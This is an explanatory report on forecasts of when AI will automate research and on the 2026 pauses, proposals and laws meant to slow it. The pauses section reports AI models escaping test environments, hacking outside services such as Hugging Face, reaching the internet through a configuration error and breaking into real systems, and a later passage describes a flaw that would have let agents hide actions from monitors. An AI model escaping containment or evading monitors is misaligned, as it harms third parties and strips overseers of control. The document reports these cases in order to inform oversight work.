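Experts have not always put human-level AI the same distance away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for AI that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short version of which appeared in 2014, found that experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040–2050. AI Impacts' latest date, 2042, falls within that range.

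### How much weight opinion deserves

AI Impacts sent invitations for its latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of recipients replied. Portfolio reports that staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If those staff expect faster progress, as the interviews suggest, including more of them would make the median forecast earlier. The effect on accuracy would depend on how much they know that others don't.

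Company researchers have money and status at stake. One interviewee, a start-up founder, said that AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars and persuading investors that they will grow. But commercial interest does not always favour dramatic claims. METR thought Anthropic described its acceleration too modestly in its August risk report. Academics have incentives too, if taking an intelligence explosion seriously can damage their reputations.

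Forecasters also influence one another. In 2024 Lifland moved his forecast from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Three years earlier he had discounted early dates because he thought people working on AI safety were biased towards them. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated slower productivity growth than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Deferring to well-informed colleagues can improve a forecast, but it makes agreement among forecasters weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

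Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show a move towards earlier dates, but they are not fully independent. The people behind all three saw the same model releases and often read one another's forecasts. If they all overestimated what those releases meant, their dates would move together. Sarma and colleagues consider the move more convincing because they treat the three methods as independent.

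Insiders know things that outsiders cannot check, because they use unreleased models and see which experiments work. The AI Futures Project argues that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is modest evidence for it. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, which would widen the gap in knowledge.

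METR's investigation supported the companies' earlier accounts of rapid internal progress, but the insiders' forecasts have to be checked separately. Observer reports that in January 2026 Amodei projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months. Nine months later, in October, OpenAI's agents still could not finish most research tasks of four to eight hours without help. Unless they improve very quickly by January 2027, his forecast will have been too early, at least for work of that kind.

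## What regulation and voluntary pauses would do to the timeline

The earliest forecasts apply only if nobody chooses to slow down. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody does, and Christiano and Mowshowitz put much the same condition on their own forecasts. Laws or the companies themselves could slow development. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work for safety reasons, which gives some idea of how much delay a company will accept.

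### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

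OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new model.

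Anthropic paused some training and testing in the summer after Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company stopped training in its riskiest reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual check or better monitoring, according to iXBT's *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* (2026) reports that outside security tests of unreleased models also stopped for several weeks, and that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

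On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay that no incident had prompted. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He also said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse more reliably.

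| Company | What stopped | How long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Riskiest reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
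| Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Still on hold |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Still on hold |

### How much delay a company can impose on itself

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning total 25 days, and Anthropic's delay to pretraining is at least six weeks. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for those six weeks, it would build a SAR at the end of October 2027 instead of in mid-September. The real delay is probably shorter, because its researchers can still run experiments and improve existing models. A company that had doubled its pace would still move about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52) even if it stopped completely for six weeks every year.

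Ongoing safeguards could delay research as much as the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. If agents did all the research, a company with a fixed budget would have to run about 17% fewer of them. In Cotra's model, where research speed rises with the square root of labour, that would slow research by about 9%, or four to five weeks a year.

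Reassigning staff could also affect the timeline. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work, will follow, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026).

Companies have delayed releases for longer than they have paused training. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, so delaying a release does little to delay autonomous AI development.

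Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it begins. However, Anthropic had disclosed in its October filing for a share offering that pretraining was delayed by more than a month. The blog accepts that the company probably moved the date, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adding that progress would still seem fast. He hoped to gain another year or two for safety work. He asked companies to accept outside evaluators on their premises, and democratic governments and the industry to regulate the pace together. He also asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export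 controls. Three rival developers backed him, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, specifically supported the outside evaluators. Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the slowdown.

Delaying a SAR by a year would require a large slowdown if the early forecasts are right. Suppose a SAR is 12 months away at the present pace. Gaining a year would mean halving that pace, and gaining two would mean cutting it to a third. For Anthropic, halving it would roughly restore the speed of 2024 and 2025, if METR's estimate is correct.

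In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the appeal into proposals for a law. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei described two ways to slow development. A government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and deployment of new models until safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, but he proposed no values for them.

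Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop their next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six 14-day waits, one per generation, would add only 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei wanted.

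A waiting period would also set a minimum time between generations. Ord's proof shows that such a minimum rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not extremely fast growth. Companies could reduce the delay by using the previous model during the wait, or by improving their models in steps too small for each new model to count as much more capable.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR with human intentions. They argue that using a misaligned SAR to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Häggström also wants development to stop. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little does not remove the danger.

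Amodei supports slowing AI development, as do Lifland and colleagues, but he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He therefore wants something different from an agreement than they do.

### The laws and agreements of 2026

The main AI laws and agreements in place by early December 2026 mostly require reports, audits or safeguards. None of them limits how fast a company may improve its models.

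| Measure | Status | What it asks of developers or governments |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the most capable models, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
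| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| US–China talks | Announced on 25 September | Share information about AI incidents and continue a dialogue |

The EU has the strongest power over individual models, since the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market. The company could still train that model in California and use it for research there. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Because the rules cover those uses, the postponement has little effect on when AI automates research.

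Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the EU, either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to measure. A government could therefore receive every required report without learning that the pace of a company's research had doubled.

Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Amodei's November proposals go further, with compulsory testing and risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company.

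The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit training. US export controls slow foreign developers by restricting their supply of advanced chips, but they don't stop American developers from going faster.

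Congress could pass AI regulation in 2027. Johnson reports that Democrats won the House of Representatives in November after a campaign marked by a backlash against AI and data centres, and that their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A bill would also have to pass the Senate, and Trump would have to sign it unless both chambers had the votes to override his veto. If a SAR arrives in 2027, Congress may have only a few months to act beforehand.

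### Whether competitors would cancel out a slowdown

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, WPXI reports. If the leading company stopped permanently and its rivals kept their pace, one of them would reach the same point within months. By the same reasoning, a law that stopped only American developers would delay the first SAR anywhere by about a year at most.

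These limits assume that followers would keep up their pace if the leader stopped. They might slow down, though, because rivals often copy methods that a leader has already shown to work. Theft would speed them up. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

Openly released models make a slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that such models trail the best closed ones by four months. But running an automated research programme also takes an enormous number of chips, so a small group that downloaded a SAR could not run millions of copies of it the way a company with large data centres could.

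This dependence on chips is the main reason to think regulation could work. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they rely on a few chip designers and manufacturers. Their data centres are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily. Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, including ways to pause particular jobs. They also suggest better tools for checking whether companies and countries keep their agreements.

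Counting chips would not be enough, because better software can drive progress on the chips a company already has. Software accounted for about 45% of progress before AI contributed much, and METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI now makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. If training compute stopped growing, progress would still continue at about 1.2 times its earlier pace (0.45 × 2.6). A cap on compute might therefore do little more than undo the recent acceleration, though it would slow progress further if researchers also needed more chips for experiments.

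Regulators would therefore have to know how companies use their chips. Outside evaluators could help, and early reviews suggest they can find problems a company has missed. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research discovered a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but the company can decide how much they see. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, who have far more independence.

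Amodei hopes Anthropic's example will press other companies to adopt its precautions. Altman's support for outside evaluators is some evidence that this can happen. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race. METR was measuring Anthropic's faster pace in the same weeks that Amodei made his September appeal. Amodei now says voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public.

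### The costs of slowing down

A slowdown would delay benefits as well as dangers. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. He also fears that a pause among democracies would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

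Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to set the pace of AI development by slowing every company except one it favoured. A badly designed pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stopped training but kept buying chips and collecting ideas, they could make up much of the lost time as soon as the pause ended.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. OpenAI used its 11-day pause to find and close routes by which agents could escape onto the internet. Anthropic said that postponing pretraining had helped it fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Short pauses can evidently improve security, but aligning a superhuman researcher is a different kind of problem, and nobody knows whether an extra year would be enough to solve it.
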